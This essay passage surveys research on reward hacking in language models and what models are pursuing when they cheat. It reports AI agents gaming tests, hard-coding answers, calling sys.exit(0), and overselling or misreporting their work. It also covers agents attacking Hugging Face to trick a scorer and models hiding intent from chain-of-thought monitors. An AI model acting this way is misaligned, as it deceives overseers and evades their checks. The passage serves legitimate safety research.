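nostalgebraist answered that he already accepted that models adapt to their beliefs about graders. He said he was claiming only that this depends on context and that part of ordinary use brings it out. Schoen replied that this was a far weaker claim than the essay had suggested, and a more reasonable one. By the end, the two seemed to agree that reward-seeking varies with context and is probably lower in ordinary use. They still disagreed about how often it occurs there. Schoen also complained that he couldn't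 pin down falsifiable predictions in an argument that relied so much on one person's use of the models.

They argued partly about the word "metagaming". nostalgebraist objected that a model can only work out what belongs to the story by thinking about the author's intentions, which are outside it. Schoen agreed that the concept is loose and could be improved, but said he had needed some way to describe how o3's reasoning changed over training.

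### Overselling in long autonomous work

The user whose experience Schoen preferred was Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt described months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished, and that they sometimes cheated.

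For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while it ran. The model added new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model reported that it had kept the old versions to preserve compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

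In another case, Greenblatt had several attempts running in parallel at improving a metric, and he asked a model to merge them and explain how they differed. One attempt had cheated blatantly. The model didn't mention this, so he wasted time combining the approaches. When he asked about cheating, the model confirmed it immediately. He says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies, although their reports on very hard tasks were often extremely misleading.

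On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Cheating was most common when the task was very hard, no clean programmatic grader existed, and a cheat was close to something legitimate that the instructions hadn't ruled out. It also seemed to increase with the amount of AI labour applied, including through running several attempts and keeping the best. Keeping the best-looking attempt would itself favour attempts that cheated.

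These conditions don't fit the simplest version of the graded-task hypothesis. Tasks without a programmatic grader should look less like training that rewards passing tests, yet Greenblatt saw more cheating on them. His setup did resemble a graded task in other ways. A planning agent assigned the work, the agents followed checklists before finishing, and other agents reviewed the results.

Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking. He thinks the models have a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, driven mostly by a mixture of motivations and habits, and that they are not deliberately working towards a goal. He blames the way companies grade tasks that are hard to check. If a grader tends to miss an omitted step but penalises a visible failure, training will reward a model for skipping the hard part and not mentioning it.

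According to nostalgebraist, the behaviours on Greenblatt's list are reflexes, because they persist even when the user obviously dislikes them. Some of them look more adaptive than that. To stop Opus 4.5 from finishing early, Greenblatt wrote instructions to be thorough, which the model often ignored. He added a checklist, and the model cited time constraints that didn't exist. He gave it a budget, and it used the budget as a reason to stop. Finally, he set up the software so that the model could exit only by printing a statement that it had completed everything, and it sometimes did so falsely. The result stayed the same while the means changed to get around each obstacle, which is how nostalgebraist defines pursuit.

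It is not strong evidence, because a language model can easily invent a new excuse without a plan. The model may also have been pursuing the end of the session rather than a good grade. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context (the amount of text it can take into account at once). Perhaps running out had led to failures in training, or a length penalty had favored short attempts.

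The model also treated AI reviewers and human users differently. It kept making excuses to the reviewers, which often worked, but it responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing. A fixed habit could also produce this difference if training had linked the habit to only one kind of message.

Greenblatt says his use is unusual, with hard tasks and long runs that push the models to their limits. He expects fewer problems in ordinary software work where a person is closely involved. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year. He was much less hopeful about tasks where even human experts disagree about the answer.

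### Run length, supervision and difficulty

One of nostalgebraist's readers suggested another explanation based on his description. Graded training tasks are mostly long runs with no person involved, while everyday programming consists of short exchanges with frequent guidance. The models may therefore be responding to the length of the run and the lack of supervision rather than to signs of a grader.

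The reader's experience was similar to Greenblatt's. The models behaved well under close supervision. But after one loop in which a model had to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, the reader found that it had declared 15 of them impossible and disabled them, and had hard-coded the expected answers for 10 others. This case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the loop was long and unsupervised and also had a visible score.

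Supervision could matter for several reasons. A person who checks in every few minutes corrects small deviations before they accumulate. The model also learns more about what the person wants from frequent messages, so it has less to guess. Or the model may deviate less because it expects a person to catch it. Only the last reason would involve the model thinking about who is checking.

Difficulty may also affect whether a model cheats. Cheating can backfire if someone notices, so a model might cheat only as a last resort. A user proposed this after spending hours with Claude Sonnet 5 trying to repair a damaged disk, and said that its odd behaviour became more extreme as it failed. Most everyday requests are well within a model's abilities, so if this is right, users would rarely see a model cheat, whether or not the task looked graded.

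### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of Sol was the measurement that had puzzled nostalgebraist. METR tries to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using methods that the task forbids. Sol, for example, hid code in intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its abilities depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

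| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The largest, 270 hours, is extrapolated far beyond the tasks, the longest of which take eight hours. METR's usual rule probably understates what Sol could do honestly, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

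When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so Sol must have cheated on every attempt at them. This could be because Sol cheats more on harder tasks or on longer runs. The tasks also look graded, so nostalgebraist's hypothesis predicts the same result. METR thinks the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

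METR didn't set out to measure motives, but it reported that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. It took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would probably have noticed more serious problems. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer such faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text, and says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.

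### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model repository Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, examined more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their findings about the agents' reasons are among the best evidence available about what capable models pursue in tasks that look graded.

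The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag, by using a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. If they had only wanted the answers, they could have stopped there. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the specified weakness. So they spent days looking for ways to make their success appear legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find other runs of the benchmark that would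 show how the scorer worked.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, writes that the reason agents gave most often for joining was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it. Other reasons were to get shared resources or solutions to specific tasks.

This is close to a natural version of the contrastive-belief experiments. A false belief about the grader made the agents discard a correct answer and look for one they thought the grader would accept. A habit of stealing answer keys wouldn't explain this, because an agent acting on that habit would have submitted the flag. The agents also kept changing their methods as they learned more, so their behaviour passes nostalgebraist's test for flexible pursuit.

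It doesn't follow that each agent wanted its own reward. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the others. Recruiting agents pressed others to volunteer, in at least one case by arguing that the volunteer had already seen the flag and so had no score left to lose. Having no score to lose removes a reason to refuse, but it gives an agent that seeks reward on the episode no reason to help. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and that they joined the attack although they realised it was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack joined quickly, but at least one declined because it judged the activity malicious.

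A reward-seeking agent might have started the project, and others might have joined because the shared messages presented it as the thing to do. Mallen's point that copies of a model can spread motivations to each other through shared notes seems relevant. The behavior of the agents that joined late is probably weaker evidence of what training made them want than the behavior of the agents that first went looking for the scorer.

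The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about altering the records of their own actions, their reasoning was always about the automated scorer. They didn't seem to be trying to hide their chains of thought, where anyone with the full transcripts could have read the plan. This fits a model that pursues a good verdict better than it fits a scheming model with long-term plans, which would have more to lose from discovery.

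A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the incident, suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that influencing the evaluator became a useful way to do it. This is hard to reconcile with the impossible tasks, unless "complete" meant "get marked as complete". In that case, the reader was suggesting that the agents wanted the task to count as solved, which differs from wanting reward mainly in what the model would do when its work isn't scored.

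The investigation is limited evidence about ordinary models. Its transcripts came only from agents that had found the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators call highly persistent, and about 5% came from Sol. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information. It also published its own report, which the investigators hadn't seen beforehand and didn't check.

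### What remains disputed

All the serious cases of cheating combine several features. METR's tasks and ExploitGym looked graded, and the runs were long and unsupervised. The hardest of METR's tasks were near the limit of Sol's abilities, and some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. The explanations differ when these features come apart:

| Explanation | Short, supervised task with a visible score | Long, unsupervised task with no score |
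|---|---|---|
| The model pursues the grade when a task looks graded | Pursues the score | Behaves ordinarily, apart from fixed habits |
| Long runs without supervision cause the trouble | Behaves ordinarily | Cheats or oversells |
| Cheating is a last resort | Cheats only if the task is too hard | Cheats only if the task is too hard |
| The model always aims at whatever grader it expects | Produces what passes | Produces what would impress a reviewer |

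Greenblatt's observations belong mostly in the right-hand column, so they favour the lower rows over the first. nostalgebraist's loops with a score are the best evidence for the first row, but he reports no figures and doesn't say how closely he supervised the loops.

Thoughts about graders are rare in OpenAI's and Anthropic's samples of ordinary use, which suggests a difference between contexts. But a model that skips the hard part of a job and reports success, as Greenblatt describes, may do so without thinking about a grader, and those measurements would not detect it.

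## How training choices change what the model learns about its grader

Two models can cheat in the same way and earn the same reward, yet learn different things. The clearest evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on coding tests also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Adding one line to the training prompt largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated just as much.

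### How cheating on tests spread

MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a pretrained model knowledge of a few ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or hints in the prompt. One was to call sys.exit(0), which ends the program before any test can fail. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where these cheats worked.

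When the model began to cheat, its scores rose on all the tests of broader misbehaviour. When researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its answers. When it worked on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Training had rewarded neither behaviour. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Safety training on ordinary chat questions then fixed the model's behaviour in chat, but much of the misbehaviour on agentic tasks remained.

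Preventing the cheating reduced the model's misalignment, and so did more varied safety training. The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers add a line to the training prompt saying that the cheat is acceptable and remove it after training. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment was 75–90% lower. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

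In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to expect wrong outputs. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations with an automated auditor, one from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague. Across five training runs without the extra line, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same as models that never did.

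A team at the UK AI Security Institute had less success with Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises its results as consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, and Jose and Stastny report that it found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Nobody has established which difference in model or training explains the disagreement. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned a great deal about graders without showing broad misalignment, so cheating or thinking about graders doesn't always lead to broad misalignment.

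### Why one line changes what the reward reinforces

Suppose the model writes exactly the same cheat with and without the extra line, and the cheat earns the same advantage A. If s is the line and x is the task, the update is proportional to

A × ∇log π(τ | s, x)

The gradient depends on how the network gets from the prompt to the response, and a line in the prompt telling the model to cheat changes that. Without the line, the model cheats when it has reason to think nobody wants it to. Jose and Stastny suppose that pretraining has linked such cheating with bad character, so strengthening it also strengthens other bad traits. With the line, cheating is a way of following instructions, and the update mostly strengthens instruction-following. Developers remove the line after training, so the model is no longer told to cheat.

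The line may also reduce how much training has to change the model. In the 2025 paper that gave the method its name, Tan and colleagues suggested that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising to the model, which leaves less pressure for a general change. In the sigmoid model from earlier, taking a cheat from a probability of 1% to 99% means raising its log-odds from −4.6 to +4.6, a shift of 9.2. If the line alone raises the starting probability to 50%, training only has to shift the log-odds by 4.6.

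Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the prompt says. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt used throughout training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so that both wanted and unwanted habits become rarer without it. When they varied the wording, the wanted habits returned, but so did some of the unwanted ones. The meaning matters too, since in the coding fine-tuning experiments in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse than instructions that encouraged it.

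*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalized the model during training when its predictions for the words of the prompt drifted from those of a reference copy. The penalty applied only to the prompt, and the reward and task stayed the same. Cheating stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. This suggests that learning to cheat involves learning to read the task differently, perhaps as an opportunity to pass a check, but it doesn't show that the model had reasoned about the grader.

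Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix faults in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, defended this view when challenged, and approved of its own cheats. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in every run without the documents.

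Documents did shape later training when they created a link that the model didn't already have. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model that read these documents and then learned to cheat judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions, while learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. The researchers think documents on this scale can add an association but don't easily override a strong one from pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems. Even so, a developer can't rely on what a model says about cheating to predict how rewarding cheating will change the model.

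### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculated models usually still cheat in the training environments, but their cheating depends on the inoculation prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt but almost never did so once the researchers removed that prompt. A similar prompt from a user may bring the behaviour back.

Africa and Holmes measured this in a fine-tuning experiment. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on code that passed the visible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. These are its results on new problems:

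| Training | Hard-codes when nobody asks | Hard-codes when the prompt asks | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | not given | 31.5% | not given |
| Cheating examples, no inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% | not given |
| Inoculation in plain English, with clean examples mixed in | 4.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% |
| Inoculation with an invented token, with clean examples mixed in | 4.4% | 29.7% | 65.1% |

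When the prompt asked for hard-coding, the inoculated model did it more than twice as often as the original. A developer who tested only ordinary requests, where the rate was 4.9%, would miss this and conclude that inoculation had almost removed the cheating.

The last row is Africa and Holmes's method. They train a new token to stand for the bad behaviour, use it as the entire inoculation prompt, and delete it from the released model so that users cannot type it. This made the behaviour harder to reach but did not remove it. They also inoculated against reckless sports advice, then used each model's weights to search for a prompt that would restore it. The search largely succeeded with Gemma and partly with OLMo, but failed with Qwen. The method failed on two other tasks, including one about agreeing with a user's wrong answers.

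A rival method, GRAFT, sends the learning from flagged examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. This comes closer to removing the behaviour, but it often lost more of the wanted skills. In the hard-coding experiment, the Qwen model trained with GRAFT could hardly write correct code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring out misalignment even if it said the opposite. Ordinary safety measures left the same problem. When they trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which made the questions look more like coding. Training a model on its own outputs, or including its reasoning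 in the training data, reduced the problem in inoculated models but didn't eliminate it. Reinforcement learning usually does both, so Anthropic's results may suffer less from hidden triggers than most fine-tuning experiments.

Inoculation prompting also has practical limits. Anthropic reports that it is hard to predict which prompt will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. In *Vili Kohonen's Shortform*, Kohonen objects that inoculation addresses how cheating spreads and is the wrong tool for stopping cheating itself. Anthropic's original experiment supports him, because the model with the extra line in its prompt kept cheating in almost every training attempt. A developer who wants working code therefore still has to fix the tests.

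### Penalising a written intention to cheat

Developers could instead use the chain of thought to find the cheats and punish them. OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published in March 2025. While training a reasoning model on coding tasks, they noticed that it cheated, for example by ending a program before the tests ran, and that it often wrote down its plan first. A monitor based on GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheats when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

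Baker and colleagues then added the monitor to the grader, so that an attempt lost reward if its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Written plans to cheat almost disappeared, and some of the cheating stopped. Much of it continued, however, and the monitor could no longer detect it because the model had stopped explaining what it was doing.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows why the written plan disappears first. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a coding problem too hard for it to solve honestly. Five attempts state a plan to cheat and then cheat, one cheats without saying so, and two try honestly and fail. All six cheats pass the tests, but the penalty reduces the reward for the five open ones to 0. Only the silent cheat earns 1, so it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts gets −0.38.

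The sentences that state the plan appear in five attempts and receive a total push of 5 × −0.38, or about −1.9. The cheating code appears in six, and its total push is 2.65 − 1.9, or about +0.75. A single update therefore discourages stating the plan and encourages cheating. Each honest failure receives the same −0.38 as each open cheat. Leaving out a sentence is also a small change, so the model will often do it by chance, but it may never find an honest solution to a very hard problem.

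If the model can solve the problem, honest successes also earn a reward of 1, so the updates reinforce them too. The penalty is most likely to teach concealment on the hardest tasks, where the incentive to cheat is strongest.

A training method removes grader pursuit only if the model stops choosing its behaviour by what it expects the grader to reward. If the method teaches the model when to hide, the model still chooses that way, but now also believes that the grader reads its reasoning. The chain of thought looks clean in both cases, so the fall in o3's written metagaming on the log test after safety training could reflect either one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the grader, or restore the conditions under which it used to cheat, and see what it does.

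### Graders that don't read the reasoning

One precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the grader. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning the grader doesn't see may contain things that training penalises in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. Developers can then read the reasoning to find problems, as long as they don't feed what they find directly back into the reward.

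In September 2026 OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. It had earlier found that language-model graders accidentally read the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

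Blind graders also don't guarantee readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using didn't meaningfully reduce monitorability, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. But by September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Astra's chains of thought are often short or nearly empty, which could explain the change even if no grader had read them. A length penalty, or greater skill at working without written reasoning, would be enough to shorten them.

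A grader that sees only the answer can still influence the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns never to mention the tests in its answers may also mention them less in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader mainly preserves evidence about what the model is pursuing, and does not stop the model from pursuing a favorable verdict on its answer.

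### Criteria that are hard to guess

Another proposal aims to make it useless for the model to pursue the grader, by making the grader's criteria unpredictable. A developer could draw the tests at random from a large set, or score answers against a detailed rubric that changes from task to task. If the model can't work out what will earn reward, its best strategy may be to do what the user wants.

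Suppose one of K equally likely criteria applies to each attempt, and a cheat satisfies only the criterion it was written for. The cheat then passes with probability 1/K, while an honest attempt passes with probability q under any of them. Cheating therefore passes less often than an honest attempt if K is greater than 1/q. Four criteria are enough for a task that the model solves 30% of the time, but a task it solves 2% of the time requires more than 50, and no number is enough for an impossible task.

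The calculation also assumes that each cheat works against only one criterion. But a call to sys.exit(0) works just as well against hidden tests, and smooth, confident writing may score well with almost any language-model judge. Hidden criteria should therefore be most useful against answers tailored to particular checks, such as the three-line Fibonacci cheat.

The evidence for this proposal is indirect. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained exploited a judge's biases only after they happened to find the features it favoured, and in two of eight runs they never found them. But uncertainty about the grader can also make a capable model think about it more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct answers, and they spent days trying to learn what else the scorer might check.

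*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes the opposite approach, in which developers tell the model which kind of evaluation applies to each training task. The model is meant to learn how its behaviour should differ between weak and strong evaluations, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour that suits a strong one. The evidence so far is two small experiments, which the paper presents as a proof of concept. Because the method trains the model to attend to its evaluation, a model that learned this too well might behave worse whenever it believed that only a weak check applied.

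### Approving steps in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent cheats that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its immediate one, but MONA updates each action using only the reward for that step. To keep the agent working towards a distant goal, an overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future, without waiting to see how they turn out.

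In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both score 1, and that the code scores 0.9 against the easy tests and 0.4 against the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the code's score to the tests' score, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.4 for thorough ones, so the updates favour easy tests. MONA counts only the tests' own score, which is 1 in both cases, so the updates favour neither.

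The actual results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were trivially easy to pass, and its code scored high on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

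In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described identical finances with more doubt for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide.

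A model can develop a hidden signal even when the grader doesn't punish an open one. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

MONA has no effect on cheats that take a single step, such as hard-coding the answers when the tests are already visible. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, because they consider the risks from today's models limited. MONA also requires that the overseer's approval not depend on results. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the outcome as approval, the hidden signals came back. A MONA agent also still has a reason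 to win the overseer's approval for its present step, even by misleading the overseer. MONA limits what an agent can gain by planning around its grader, but a model trained this way could still pursue the grader's approval.

### Satisfying a cheap desire for reward

If training does leave a model wanting reward, developers could provide it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this desire to hunger, which doesn't stop people from being good as long as they can eat without stealing. A model that wants a high score on its current task would be easy to satisfy. Developers could promise it full reward unless they catch it undermining their control. To keep the promise, they could compute an update with a reward of 1 on a copy of the model that they never deploy. The model would then gain little by cheating, and its other motives, such as wanting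 to help, could have more influence.

To set the payment, developers would offer the model a choice on real tasks between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the model was roughly indifferent, then offer it throughout deployment. The model's trust matters as much as the amount. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the developers will keep their promise, the payment is worth only about 0.99 × 0.6, or 59%, of what it wants most. A model that cared only about such rewards would have reason to try subversion if it expected to succeed more than 59% of the time.

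Like inoculation prompting, satiation tries to reduce the influence of an unwanted motive when the model is doing real work, but neither method removes the motive. Satiation could also make a model lazy, since the desire for reward may be what keeps it working after its code has failed the tests ten times. Further training could restore the effort but might also make the model want more than developers can easily give. And if a model mostly wants reward but also has a small ambition for power, satisfying its desire for reward leaves the ambition for power to drive its behavior. Redwood Research therefore sees the method as most useful for models that are too weak to take control and whose main fault is cutting corners on work that is hard to check.

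So far, this case rests almost entirely on argument. Redwood Research reports two informal conversations in which the author showed Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the proposal and offered it a donation to charity or a chance of something it might prefer. In both, the model denied having hidden preferences of the kind the proposal describes, and in one it reluctantly chose the donation. The denials may be true, but the author notes that the model also seemed to think it wasn't supposed to have such preferences.
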